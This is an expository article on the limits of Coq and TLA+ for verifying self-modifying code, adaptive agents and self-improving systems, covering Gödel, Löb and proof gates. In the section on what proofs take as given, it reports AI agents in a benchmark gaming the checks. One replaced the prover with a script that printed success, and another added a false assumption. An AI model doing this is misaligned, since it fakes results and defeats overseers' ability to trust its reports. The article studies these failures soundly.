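# Limits of Coq, TLA+ and similar verification tools for self-modifying code and adaptive multi-agent systems

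## What Coq and TLA+ check, and what they take as fixed

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or exhaustive search by computer, to establish that a hardware or software design behaves as its designers intend. Unlike testing, which runs a program on some inputs, it covers every run that a mathematical description of the program allows. Engineers and researchers have applied it to compilers, operating systems, file systems and cloud databases. In a proof assistant, such as Coq (now Rocq), people or machines write proofs that a small kernel checks step by step. A model checker, such as TLC, searches the reachable states of a model for one that violates a stated property. TLC works on models written in TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport designed for systems in which several processes run at once.

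Coq and TLA+ both start from a description of the system's rules, but some systems change their rules. Self-modifying code loads, generates or alters code while it runs. An adaptive agent changes its rules for choosing actions based on what it observes, for example by learning, and in a multi-agent system several such agents react to one another. Whether a proof still applies after the system changes depends on what the proof took as fixed.

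### A lock in a proof assistant

Suppose two agents share a printer guarded by a lock. Each agent cycles through three conditions: idle, waiting for the lock, and holding it. A waiting agent may take the lock only if no agent holds it. With three conditions for each agent, the system has nine possible states. Starting with both agents idle, it can reach eight of them. The rule prevents it from reaching the ninth, in which both agents hold the lock. An invariant is a property that is true in every reachable state, so "at most one agent holds the lock" is an invariant of this system.

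To prove that in Coq, the user first writes definitions: a type with the three values `Idle`, `Waiting` and `Holding`, a relation that lists the permitted moves from one pair of values to the next, and a predicate `reachable`, true of the starting pair and of any pair that one permitted move produces from a reachable pair. The theorem is then one line:

```
forall s, reachable s -> s <> (Holding, Holding)
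```

In every reachable pair of states, at most one agent holds the lock. The proof is by induction. The starting pair satisfies this condition. Requesting or releasing the lock creates no new holder, and an agent takes the lock only when nobody has it.

In Coq, a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof is an expression of that type. Users rarely write the whole expression themselves. They build it with commands called tactics, and the closing command `Qed` passes the result to the kernel, which checks the proof by checking its type. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) concludes that trust in the proof therefore depends entirely on the kernel. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time by building a bad proof, but a sound kernel will reject that proof.

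*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) puts Coq's "small" kernel at around 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 of C, and it has had critical bugs. Several concerned the check that a recursive function calls itself only on smaller inputs. Without this check, a function that merely calls itself could have any type, including the type of proofs of a falsehood. In response, the MetaCoq project proved a type-checker correct and complete against a written specification of Coq's logic. However, *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) still described a certified kernel for logics of this family as missing after some 30 years of attempts.

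The lock above exists only inside Coq. For a program that already exists in another language, the user must first embed that language's syntax or its semantics, as *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) explains, or else write the program in Coq from the start and extract code from it. Statements about ordinary code often take the form of a Hoare triple, {P} S {Q}: if P is true when the program S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true at the end. For example:

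{x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}

Hoare's rule for assignments reduces this to arithmetic. Replacing x with x + 1 in the condition on the right gives x + 1 = 4, which follows from x = 3. A triple for the lock would be {nobody holds it} agent 1 takes it {only agent 1 holds it}. Each triple includes the program text S, which becomes awkward once a program can change its own text.

### The same lock in TLA+

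A TLA+ specification describes a system as a set of behaviours, each an infinite sequence of states, where a state assigns a value to every variable. For the lock, one variable is enough:

```
CONSTANT Agents
VARIABLE state

Init       == state = [a \in Agents |-> "idle"]

Request(a) == /\ state[a] = "idle"
              /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![a] = "waiting"]
Acquire(a) == /\ state[a] = "waiting"
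              /\ \A b \in Agents : state[b] # "holding"
              /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![a] = "holding"]
Release(a) == /\ state[a] = "holding"
              /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![a] = "idle"]

Next  == \E a \in Agents : Request(a) \/ Acquire(a) \/ Release(a)
Spec  == Init /\ [][Next]_state

Mutex == \A a, b \in Agents :
           (state[a] = "holding" /\ state[b] = "holding") => a = b
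```

`Init` fixes the starting states. A prime marks a variable's value after a step, so `Acquire(a)` relates a state in which agent a is waiting and no agent is holding to the next state, in which a is holding. `Next`, the next-state action, combines every permitted step into the system's transition relation. `Spec` requires a behaviour to start in an `Init` state and each step to either obey `Next` or leave `state` unchanged. Engineers who find the notation forbidding can write in PlusCal, which resembles a simple programming language, and use a translator to turn it into TLA+. Labels in PlusCal determine how much happens in a single step.

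`Mutex`, which states that no two agents hold the lock together, is a safety property. It rules out something bad, and any violation occurs at a definite point in a behaviour. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every waiting agent gets the lock. Lamport (2025) notes in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that no finite part of a behaviour can refute a liveness property, because the awaited event may still come. `Spec` as it stands guarantees no liveness, since it allows the agents to stop for ever, so it needs fairness conditions. Weak fairness requires an action to happen eventually if it stays continuously possible. This isn't enough for the lock, because agent 2 can take and return it over and over, so that agent 1's chance to acquire it keeps appearing and vanishing. A waiting agent 1 will eventually get the lock if every holder eventually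 releases it and `Acquire` obeys strong fairness, which requires an action to happen eventually if it becomes possible again and again.

TLC checks the specification by enumerating its reachable states. The user supplies a value for `Agents`, such as two agents. TLC begins with the initial states, computes every successor, tests the invariant on each new state, and stops when no new states appear. For two agents it finds eight states and no violation, but this result doesn't cover any other number of agents. With twenty agents the same lock has about 11.5 million reachable states, and as more are added there are soon too many states to enumerate.

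Model checking a small instance can miss errors that occur only in larger ones. *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta* (Konnov, Kuppe and Merz, 2022) considers an algorithm by which computers in a ring detect that all of them have finished, with a known error in how they pass a token. TLC finds the error with four or more computers, but with three or fewer the faulty definition is correct, so checking at that size cannot reveal the problem. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an accidental error in a specification from the database company MongoDB, which wrongly let one transaction use two routers that read data as of different times. Model checking had missed it because the configuration had only one router. Lamport treats the choice of instance as an engineering judgement, and still rates model checking above ordinary testing for finding errors.

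TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, removes the restriction to a finite instance. Its user writes a proof that covers any number of agents, and the core of the proof is a rule with two premises:

- Init ⇒ Inv
- Inv ∧ [Next]ᵥ ⇒ Inv′

If both premises hold, then Inv is true in every state of every behaviour of Spec. The rule does not refer to the set of reachable states, so the work needed to apply it does not depend on how many there are. For the lock, `Mutex` together with a statement of which values `state` may take satisfies both premises, by the same three-case argument as in Coq.

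For most systems, knowing that the target property holds now is not enough to prove that it holds after the next step. Cheng and colleagues describe a proof about Raft, a protocol by which servers elect a leader, in which the target was that no two servers lead in the same term. The proof needs the stronger invariant that every leader has votes from a quorum and each voter backs at most one candidate per term. Any two quorums share a voter, so two leaders in one term would have to be the same server. Finding such invariants is the laborious part. The best AI agent that Cheng and colleagues tested proved 31 of 70 targets from real systems, and failed attempts mostly ended with the necessary invariants missing or the argument unfinished.

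TLAPS also has a larger trusted base than Coq, meaning that more has to be correct for a proof to mean what it says. TLAPS splits a proof into obligations and sends them to separate automatic provers. Those provers are part of the trusted base because TLAPS has no small kernel of its own that rechecks everything. For Konnov and colleagues, the trusted base also includes some elementary facts about sums, which they used without proof because they had no library of such facts.

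### When the rule becomes a variable

So far the locking rule has been part of `Next`, beyond the reach of anything the agents do. To let it change, add a second variable, `strict`, which starts as TRUE. `Acquire` now looks at who holds the lock only while `strict` is TRUE, and a new action can switch the variable off for good:

```
Acquire(a) == /\ state[a] = "waiting"
              /\ (strict => \A b \in Agents : state[b] # "holding")
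              /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![a] = "holding"]
              /\ strict' = strict
SwitchOff  == /\ strict
              /\ strict' = FALSE
              /\ state' = state
```

`Init` gains the condition `strict = TRUE`, `Next` gains `SwitchOff`, and `Request` and `Release` also leave `strict` unchanged. The modeller has to write out that a variable is unchanged because mathematics has no convention that unmentioned variables keep their values.

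With two agents, the model can now reach 17 states, which are the same eight as before with the rule on and all nine combinations with it off. TLC finds a violation of `Mutex` in five steps.

| Step | Action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | idle | idle | TRUE |
| 1 | Request(1) | waiting | idle | TRUE |
| 2 | Acquire(1) | holding | idle | TRUE |
| 3 | Request(2) | holding | waiting | TRUE |
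| 4 | SwitchOff | holding | waiting | FALSE |
| 5 | Acquire(2) | holding | holding | FALSE |

Coq and TLA+ can therefore describe systems whose rules change, because a rule can be treated as data. The transition relation one level up stays fixed and determines how the current rule governs the agents and how one rule may replace another. Lamport notes in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that an operational semantics, a precise account of how programs in a language execute, turns any program in that language into a state machine. For self-modifying code, the state includes the program text, and the machine that executes the text supplies the fixed relation. For a learning agent, the state includes whatever the agent has learned, and the learning procedure is part of `Next`.

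The check succeeded, however, because the modeller had listed both rules that could arise and spelled out the effect of each in `Acquire`. If agents can instead write new rules, the variable `rule` can be modelled as the set of situations in which taking the lock is allowed, which an agent can replace with any other set at any time. `Mutex` is then false, because one of the available sets allows taking the lock in every situation. A proof becomes possible again if the replacing action accepts only sets that contain no situation in which someone already holds the lock. For two agents, there are 16 such sets and 128 reachable states, which TLC can enumerate. For any number of agents, a proof in TLAPS or Coq needs only the stronger invariant "`Mutex`, and the current rule is an acceptable one", and it covers any acceptable rule, including those nobody has thought of yet.

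The only difficulty left is deciding whether to accept a new rule. Here a rule is a finite table, so the system can inspect every entry before adopting it. If the new rule is an arbitrary program, such an inspection may not be possible.

Learning affects this proof only if it changes which steps are possible. `Next` doesn't specify which agent moves or when, so the original eight-state result already covers an agent that learns the best moment to ask for the printer, and one that learns to ask constantly to hinder the other.

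### What every such proof takes as given

Even a flawless check depends on three things the checker does not establish: the semantics under which the rules run, the specification, and the match between the model and the real system. Self-modification and adaptation make all three harder to rely on.

The semantics defines what a rule, an instruction or a program text does when it runs. In Hoare's logic, {P} S {R} and {R} T {Q} together yield {P} S; T {Q}. This step is sound only if running S does not change T. If S overwrites T, the premise about T describes code that will never run. Self-modifying code can still be verified by treating it as data in memory and proving properties of the processor or interpreter that reads it, but the proof must then track the code's contents at every step. Similarly, a model of an adaptive system must either include the learning procedure or allow for anything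 that procedure could produce. These methods work only if there is some underlying layer that the program cannot change. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, an AI agent assigned to prove theorems replaced the TLAPS executable with a script that printed a success message for all 214 obligations. The researchers grade every submission in a fresh environment with untouched tools, so the agent cannot change the checker used for grading.

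A specification can be wrong even if every proof about it is correct. Lamport gives the example of a sorting program whose postcondition requires only that the final array be in order, which a program can satisfy by setting every entry to zero. He adds that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Cheng and colleagues found 46 issues in specifications of real systems while preparing their benchmark, although engineers had already model-checked most of those specifications heavily.

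Having language models write the specifications has not removed the problem. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models on writing TLA+ from English descriptions. With the best prompting method, 8.6% of the results passed TLC. The models were small or already dated, so the figure is a poor guide to the strongest current systems. A pass meant only that TLC found no fault in the configuration it ran, and a specification can pass even if it omits a fairness condition or states too weak a requirement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, also identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of model translations from English into a formal planning language kept the meaning, though the review rates the certainty of most of its main findings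 as very low.

Self-modification can also make a specification out of date. The invariant `Mutex` refers to the status value "holding". If a rewritten agent starts printing while its status is still "idle", the invariant stays true even though the printouts come out mixed. Adaptive agents may also search for anything that satisfies the requirement as written, even if it defeats the purpose. One agent in the TLAPS-Bench runs added an assumption equivalent to "false", from which any theorem follows, and so "proved" a property of the coordination service ZooKeeper. The benchmark now locks the specification and the theorem statements against editing.

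TLA+ also limits what a specification can require. Lamport points out that it cannot express the claim that 99% of a system's behaviours end correctly, because its properties concern every behaviour. Much of what people know about learned behaviour is statistical in this way. A modeller can replace the probabilities with a list of possible outcomes, but the proof must then hold for every outcome on the list, however unlikely.

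Neither tool checks that the model matches the real system, and engineers have found mismatches in systems that carried proofs. In the lock example, `Acquire` checks for a holder and takes the lock in a single step. If real agents check first and take the lock afterwards, two of them can see it free and both take it. A model that separates the two actions violates `Mutex` in six steps, but the original proof does not reveal this. Correctness also depends on the environment. Lamport remarks that Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor gives wrong answers if the operating system can change its variables arbitrarily, so a modeller has to state what a program assumes about its environment, and should usually assume as little as possible.

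An adaptive agent's environment consists largely of other adaptive agents, so an assumption that was true of them when the modeller wrote it may later become false. The lock's safety proof has a good chance of remaining valid, since it assumes only that every agent takes the printer through `Acquire`. The liveness argument assumes that every holder eventually releases the lock, so it fails once any agent learns to keep the lock indefinitely.

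## Theorems on programs that rewrite themselves

The agents sharing a printer could check a new locking rule before adopting it, because the rule was a finite table. If the new rule is an arbitrary program, no checking procedure gives the right answer every time. The obstacle is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's text and runs H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

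Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what a program computes. A program computes a partial function, which may give no output for some inputs because the program runs forever on them. Rice proved that if some programs compute functions with a given property and others do not, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as the number of instructions, which an algorithm can count.

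Safety often concerns what a program does while running, such as printing without the lock, and not only its final output. For such properties, a direct argument from the halting problem is simpler.

### A program that stays safe until another one stops

Take any program M and an input w, and build a program R that works as follows:

1. R simulates one step of M on w, in memory that nothing else uses.
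2. If M has not stopped, R goes back to step 1.
3. If M has stopped, R overwrites its own next instruction with one that prints without taking the lock, and then executes it.

Building R is mechanical and doesn't require knowing whether M stops. If M runs forever, R keeps repeating the first two steps and never touches the printer. If M stops, R rewrites itself and breaks the rule. R is therefore safe forever if and only if M never stops on w. A procedure that could decide, for every self-modifying program, whether it is safe forever would solve the halting problem.

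If R is unsafe, running it for long enough exposes the violation, but no amount of running shows that it is safe. A Coq proof can show this for many programs. For example, a short induction is enough if M is a plain endless loop. But as long as Coq proves no falsehoods, some safe programs have no Coq proof of their safety. A computer can list all Coq proofs one after another, so if every safe R had a proof, the computer could run M while searching the list until either M halted or a proof that R is safe appeared, and that would again solve the halting problem.

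### Self-modification adds no computing power

R would be just as difficult if it rewrote nothing. The forbidden print instruction could be in the program from the start, behind a test of whether M has stopped, and R would behave the same way.

A fixed interpreter can run any self-modifying program, because the program's text is part of the state. Debray, Coogan and Townsend define such an interpreter for a small assembly language in *On the Semantics of Self-Unpacking Malware Code*. Its single transition function fetches the number stored at the current address, decodes it as an instruction and executes it. *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* gives a constructive method for turning self-modifying programs into non-modifying ones. Interpretation need not be slow, since the universal interpreter in *Pimp my fixpoint* (2026), for a standard model of a computer with addressable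 memory, spends only constant time on each simulated instruction.

The same undecidability therefore applies to programs that never change, yet engineers have verified particular compilers and operating systems.

Results differ somewhat for weaker models of computation. Reiter's *On Self-Modifying Programs* (1972) converts self-modifying Ianov schemata, which are simplified flowcharts, into equivalent fixed ones. The result excludes certain programs that can grow. Touili and Ye's *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) starts with pushdown systems, which have a finite set of rules and an unbounded stack, and adds rules that replace one rule with another. Because there are only finitely many possible rule sets, the control state can store the current one, much as the variable `strict` did for the lock. This produces an ordinary pushdown system, for which algorithms can decide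 which states are reachable. However, each control point needs a copy for every possible rule set, so thirty rules multiply the number of control points by about a billion. Touili and Ye therefore designed algorithms that analyse the self-modifying system directly.

Self-modification removes the stable program text on which most practical proofs and analyses rely. An analyser usually starts from a control-flow graph, a map of which instructions may follow which. In one of Touili and Ye's examples, a `mov` instruction turns a `push` into a jump by changing a single byte from ff to 0c. A graph built from the original bytes lacks that jump.

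Debray and colleagues divide a run of a self-modifying program into phases, with a new phase beginning when the program is about to execute a location that it has written during the current one. They prove that every instruction executed within a phase is the one that was at its address when the phase began. Ordinary analysis therefore works on each phase separately, provided the analyst knows the code at its start. The Rustock malware, for example, needs three such snapshots of the code: an unpacking routine, the loader it unpacks, and the hidden program that the loader unpacks in turn. Finding the snapshots in advance can be as hard as any other question about what a program computes. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, and *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026) extends a Coq-based tool to support them.

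### A claimed choice between certification and generality

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. Gumbau Mezquita numbers all programs, writes φₓ for the function that program x computes, and treats safety as a set P of acceptable functions. A transition operator Φ maps each program's number to that of the program that replaces it after one round of self-modification. In the basic definition, Φ may be any computable function that always returns an answer.

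The main theorem adds some conditions. The new program's behaviour must depend only on the old program's behaviour, and not on how someone wrote it. Φ must make at least one safe program unsafe. The program that never answers anything must count as unsafe, and must still be unsafe after the step. Under these conditions, no algorithm decides for every x whether the following holds:

φₓ ∈ P ⇔ φ_Φ(x) ∈ P

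In words, the program has the same safety status before and after the step. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, which is nontrivial because the program that never answers has it (it is unsafe both times) and the safe program that Φ makes unsafe lacks it. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can decide whether a system will be safe after the next step, even when told that it is safe now. If so, only systems whose behaviour eventually stops changing could be given lasting certification, and the paper classes these as narrow and no longer general.

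The inference has a gap. The proof contrasts a safe program with an unsafe one, so the difficulty may lie only in telling which one is safe now, which the corollary assumes is already known. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the operator discards every answer except the one for input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm given that the program is safe now can always answer "no".

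For other operators the conclusion holds. Let "safe" mean that a program answers input 0, and let Φ turn a program into one that treats every input as the original treated input 1. For any program M, we can write a program that answers input 0 at once and, on input 1, runs M and answers when M halts. This program is safe, but after Φ is applied once, it is safe if and only if M halts. No general method can decide whether M halts, so a designer who permits arbitrary rewriting cannot count on a general method for predicting whether a safe system will stay safe.

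But a designer doesn't have to permit arbitrary rewriting. Suppose that a fixed routine answers input 0 and the system can rewrite everything else any number of times. The certificate "answers input 0" remains valid even if the system's behaviour never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting Φ to a small set of permitted transformations can take a system outside the theorem, though it also reduces the system's capacity to improve. The remaining claim, that such a system is no longer general, depends on a definition that links generality to unrestricted self-modification.

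The paper also proves that a program can always evade a checker that observes its behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage, by behaving well on exactly those inputs. This is a sound warning about testing, but Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, because no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs. A proof checker doesn't have to inspect them all. For example, the induction for the lock covers infinitely many runs with an argument in three cases.

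### The price of demanding a proof

A less restrictive design lets the agent propose any program, but adopts a proposal only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that the new program maintains a fixed invariant. If the original system satisfies the invariant, so does every later version, as with the acceptable locking rules. The agent must not be able to modify the gate that accepts or rejects proposals, because Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about a replacement for its own proof checker.

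Such a gate rejects some safe changes. For example, a change might add a background search for a contradiction in the gate's own logic and print without the lock if the search succeeds. If the logic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the change is harmless. Proving it harmless would require the logic to prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, so the gate has to reject the change.

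That particular change is unimportant on its own, but it belongs to an infinite family. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that judge whether a change is an improvement. A gate is sound if everything it accepts is a real improvement, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. No gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

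The proof scores a program 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program p scores 0. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own text, so there is a candidate q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Either decision is wrong, because q is no better than p if the gate accepts it and better than p if the gate rejects it. A randomized gate also fails, even if it is allowed to err up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to construct, but q still exists.

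A gate that rejects everything is trivially sound. A gate that demands proofs is also sound if its proof system is, and it is far more useful, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list every pair of programs that such a gate would accept, but not every real improvement, since the old program may score 0 only because it runs forever, which no finite observation can confirm. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Rice's theorem limits self-improvement in practice without ruling it out.

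In practice, the difficulty of finding proofs will probably matter more than the fact that some don't exist. The best AI agent in the TLAPS-Bench tests proved fewer than half of its targets, and a gate requiring proofs would have rejected the rest whether or not they were true.

Time limits also avoid the impossibility. If the score counts only what a program does within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, the gate can simulate them all and decide correctly on each one. The contrary candidate q no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps. Moser and colleagues checked this result and their main impossibility theorems in Lean, another proof assistant.

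A gate of this kind can still approve a series of updates that steadily make the program worse. For example, suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and abandons another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from ten to five. If each version is proved to satisfy an invariant in full, that invariant can't erode this way, but any property the specification omits still can.

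### Bounded risk and endless change

Most gates in use today rely on statistical judgement instead of proof. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can allow self-modification to continue for ever while keeping the total risk bounded. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a change if the change is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts a change if the change is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

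- Σ δₙ < ∞, which leaves a positive probability that the gate never accepts an unsafe change;
- Σ TPRₙ = ∞, which prevents the gate from achieving this by gradually ceasing to accept anything.

A classifier reduces each proposed change to a few measured features and predicts from them whether the change is safe. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, any region that the classifier accepts will contain some of each. Under a condition on how strongly the two distributions differ, a standard inequality, Hölder's, then gives

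TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where β lies between 0 and 1, and C is a constant that depends on the two distributions. Suppose the designer lets δₙ fall as 1/n², and β is 2/3. Then TPRₙ is at most C/n^(4/3), and these terms add up to less than 4C however long the process runs. The classifier in effect stops accepting improvements. The result holds whenever the permitted risk falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. If the risk falls only just fast enough for its sum to be finite, for example as 1/(n (ln n)²), a classifier may be able to meet both requirements.

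Scrivens calculates the exact upper limit on the sum of a classifier's acceptance rates for safe changes over a finite number of steps. With a total risk budget of 1, and safe and unsafe changes one standard deviation apart, the sum is at most about 87 over a million steps. For a verifier that accepted half of the safe changes, it would be 500,000.

The verifier certifies a ball of parameter settings around θ₀, a setting that someone has already checked. Let m be the margin by which the behaviour at θ₀ avoids a violation, and let L be a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the behaviour can change per unit of distance in the parameters. The verifier accepts a setting θ if its distance from θ₀ is less than m/L. The behaviour at θ then differs from the behaviour at θ₀ by less than m, so no accepted setting is unsafe and δₙ is 0. If each proposal has the same positive chance of falling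 inside the ball, the sum of the TPRₙ is infinite.

This meets both requirements, but it is a modest form of endless self-improvement. The requirements count accepted changes, not progress, and every accepted setting lies in the same ball around θ₀. Going beyond the ball requires a new check at a new centre. The comparison also does not show that proof is inherently better than classification, since the classifier uses only a few features and the verifier uses all the parameters. A classifier whose feature was the distance from θ₀ could apply the same test. The impossibility theorem would not cover that classifier, because the ball contains no unsafe changes and so lacks the overlap that the theorem assumes.

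Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by varying 147,456 additional parameters in small adapters. The model counted as safe if its perplexity on held-out text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning (16.3). The verifier therefore certifies that the model has not become much worse at prediction, and a model can pass while giving dangerous advice or following a malicious instruction.

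All 50 tested settings inside the ball were safe by this definition. Of the 100 tested outside it, 8 were unsafe, so the gate would have rejected 92 safe changes. It accepted 50 of the 142 safe settings, which gives the reported true positive rate of 0.352.

The zero error rate also depends on an estimate of L. Scrivens did not derive L for this experiment but measured how perplexity changed along 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five. With that estimate, the formula m/L gives a radius of about 97, which Scrivens capped at 2.53. Random directions are a weak basis for a worst-case limit. If perplexity varies roughly linearly over short distances, its slope along a random direction in 147,456 dimensions is typically around 1/384 of its steepest slope, and training tends to move parameters in steep directions. With constants derived by formula instead, the certified region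 fits about 3.5 training steps in a model of GPT-2's dimensions and about 2.3 in one the size of Qwen-7B (about seven billion parameters).

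## Whether a system can prove its successor safe

A gate that requires proofs keeps every later version of a program safe, as long as the gate itself is never replaced. But if a system may improve any of its parts, one of the proposed changes will eventually be a new gate, such as a faster proof checker or a successor that does its own checking. To approve it, the system has to show that proofs nobody has written yet can be trusted. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit how far it can do this.

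### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Numbers can encode proofs, and checking a proof is a calculation, so "T proves φ" is a statement about numbers, written □φ. The symbol ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1. T is consistent exactly when ¬□⊥ is true.

In this notation, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that T cannot prove ¬□⊥ unless T is inconsistent. Martin Löb's more general theorem (1955) is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The formula □φ → φ means that φ is true if T proves it, so T can prove this only for sentences φ that it proves anyway. Gödel's theorem is the case in which φ is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

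The proof uses three facts about T. Whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that it does, because it can reproduce the check. From □(φ → ψ) and □φ, T can derive □ψ. And T proves □φ → □□φ. The proof also needs a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Gödel's diagonal construction supplies one, much as the recursion theorem gives a program access to its own text. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each of these lines:

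1. L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because T proves line 1 and can reason about its own proofs.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), by the same kind of reasoning.
4. □L → □φ, because □L also yields □□L.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because L is equivalent to line 5.
7. □L, because T has just proved L.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when an agent can approve building a successor much like itself. They call agents that can do this "tiling" because the pattern repeats. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in a formal theory T that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

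The agent can prove from the successor's code that the successor takes an action b only if □Safe(b), but it needs to prove that the successor takes b only if Safe(b). It could close the gap by proving □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b that the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves Safe(b) for every such b. An agent that could prove the implication for all actions would therefore have a proof that every action is safe, including printing without the lock. If T can also prove that printing without the lock is unsafe, T is inconsistent and proves everything.

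The agent could instead work out each action the successor will take and prove that action safe directly. Löb's theorem allows this, but a successor whose actions the agent can all work out in advance is little improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that the agent not have to predict its successor's actions, which they call the Vingean principle.

People who design a gate avoid the obstacle because they reason outside T. They assume that T proves only truths and conclude that whatever the gate accepts is safe. Giving the agent the same assumption as an extra axiom doesn't help, because Löb's theorem also applies to the resulting stronger theory.

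### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

One option is to let the successor reason in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, but the series ends at T₀. Starting at an infinite index doesn't help, because every descending sequence of such indices is finite. Each successor also loses the ability to prove some theorems. For example, T₁ proves Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of numbers eventually reach zero even though they grow enormously at first, but T₀ does not.

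Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give an infinite series of theories, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, in which each theory justifies trusting proofs in the next and none falls below a fixed minimum strength. In the simplest version, each Uₙ contains the principle that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. This version is inconsistent. U₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁. U₀ therefore justifies trusting its own proofs, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

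The repair is to apply the principle in Uₙ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets. A calculation can settle whether any particular n meets this condition, but U₀ cannot prove that every n does, so raising the indices no longer works. The drawback is that U₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent, which almost all mathematicians believe to be false. This happens because adding "every n meets the condition" to U₀ would bring the contradiction back, so U₀ proves that some n fails to meet it, and such an n would encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF.

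Another of their constructions adds a constant κ, which stands for some whole number. The axioms allow the step from "there is a proof of φ" to φ only if κ is above zero, and κ − 1 must replace κ in the conclusion. If the successor proves an action safe for κ steps, its predecessor can therefore conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The axioms are consistent because they permit no such step when κ = 0, and if they are true for one value of κ, they are also true for the next. But the theory cannot prove how large κ is, or even that it is above zero, so the agent gets a guarantee for an unspecified number of steps. Only someone reasoning outside the theory can see that this number may be arbitrarily large.

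### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

A system can also rely on a weaker claim about its successor. Before adopting a new proof checker, it can require a proof that the new checker accepts only formulas that the old one could also have accepted. This proof doesn't need to show that those formulas are true. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a working system of this kind.

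Milawa's kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 lines define a checker called `logic.proofp`, which accepts a proof only if it spells out every step using the basic rules of the logic. The rest of the kernel processes four commands:

- `def` defines a recursive function, and requires a proof that the function always terminates. As in Coq, unchecked recursion would let in falsehoods, for example through the definition f(x) = f(x) + 1.
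- `witness` defines a function that picks out an object with a given property if one exists. Milawa's logic has no "there exists", so its users express existence through such functions.
- `verify` submits a formula with a proof. If the current checker accepts the proof, the kernel adds the formula to its list of theorems.
- `switch` names a function to replace the current checker.

The kernel obeys `switch` only if the user has already proved a formula called the fidelity claim, which is roughly:

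```
for all x, axioms, thms, atbl:
  if new-proofp accepts x,
  then there is a p such that
       logic.proofp accepts p, and
       p and x have the same conclusion
```

Here `axioms` and `thms` are the current lists of axioms and theorems, and `atbl` records how many arguments each function takes. A checker that rejects every proof would satisfy the claim, though it would be useless.

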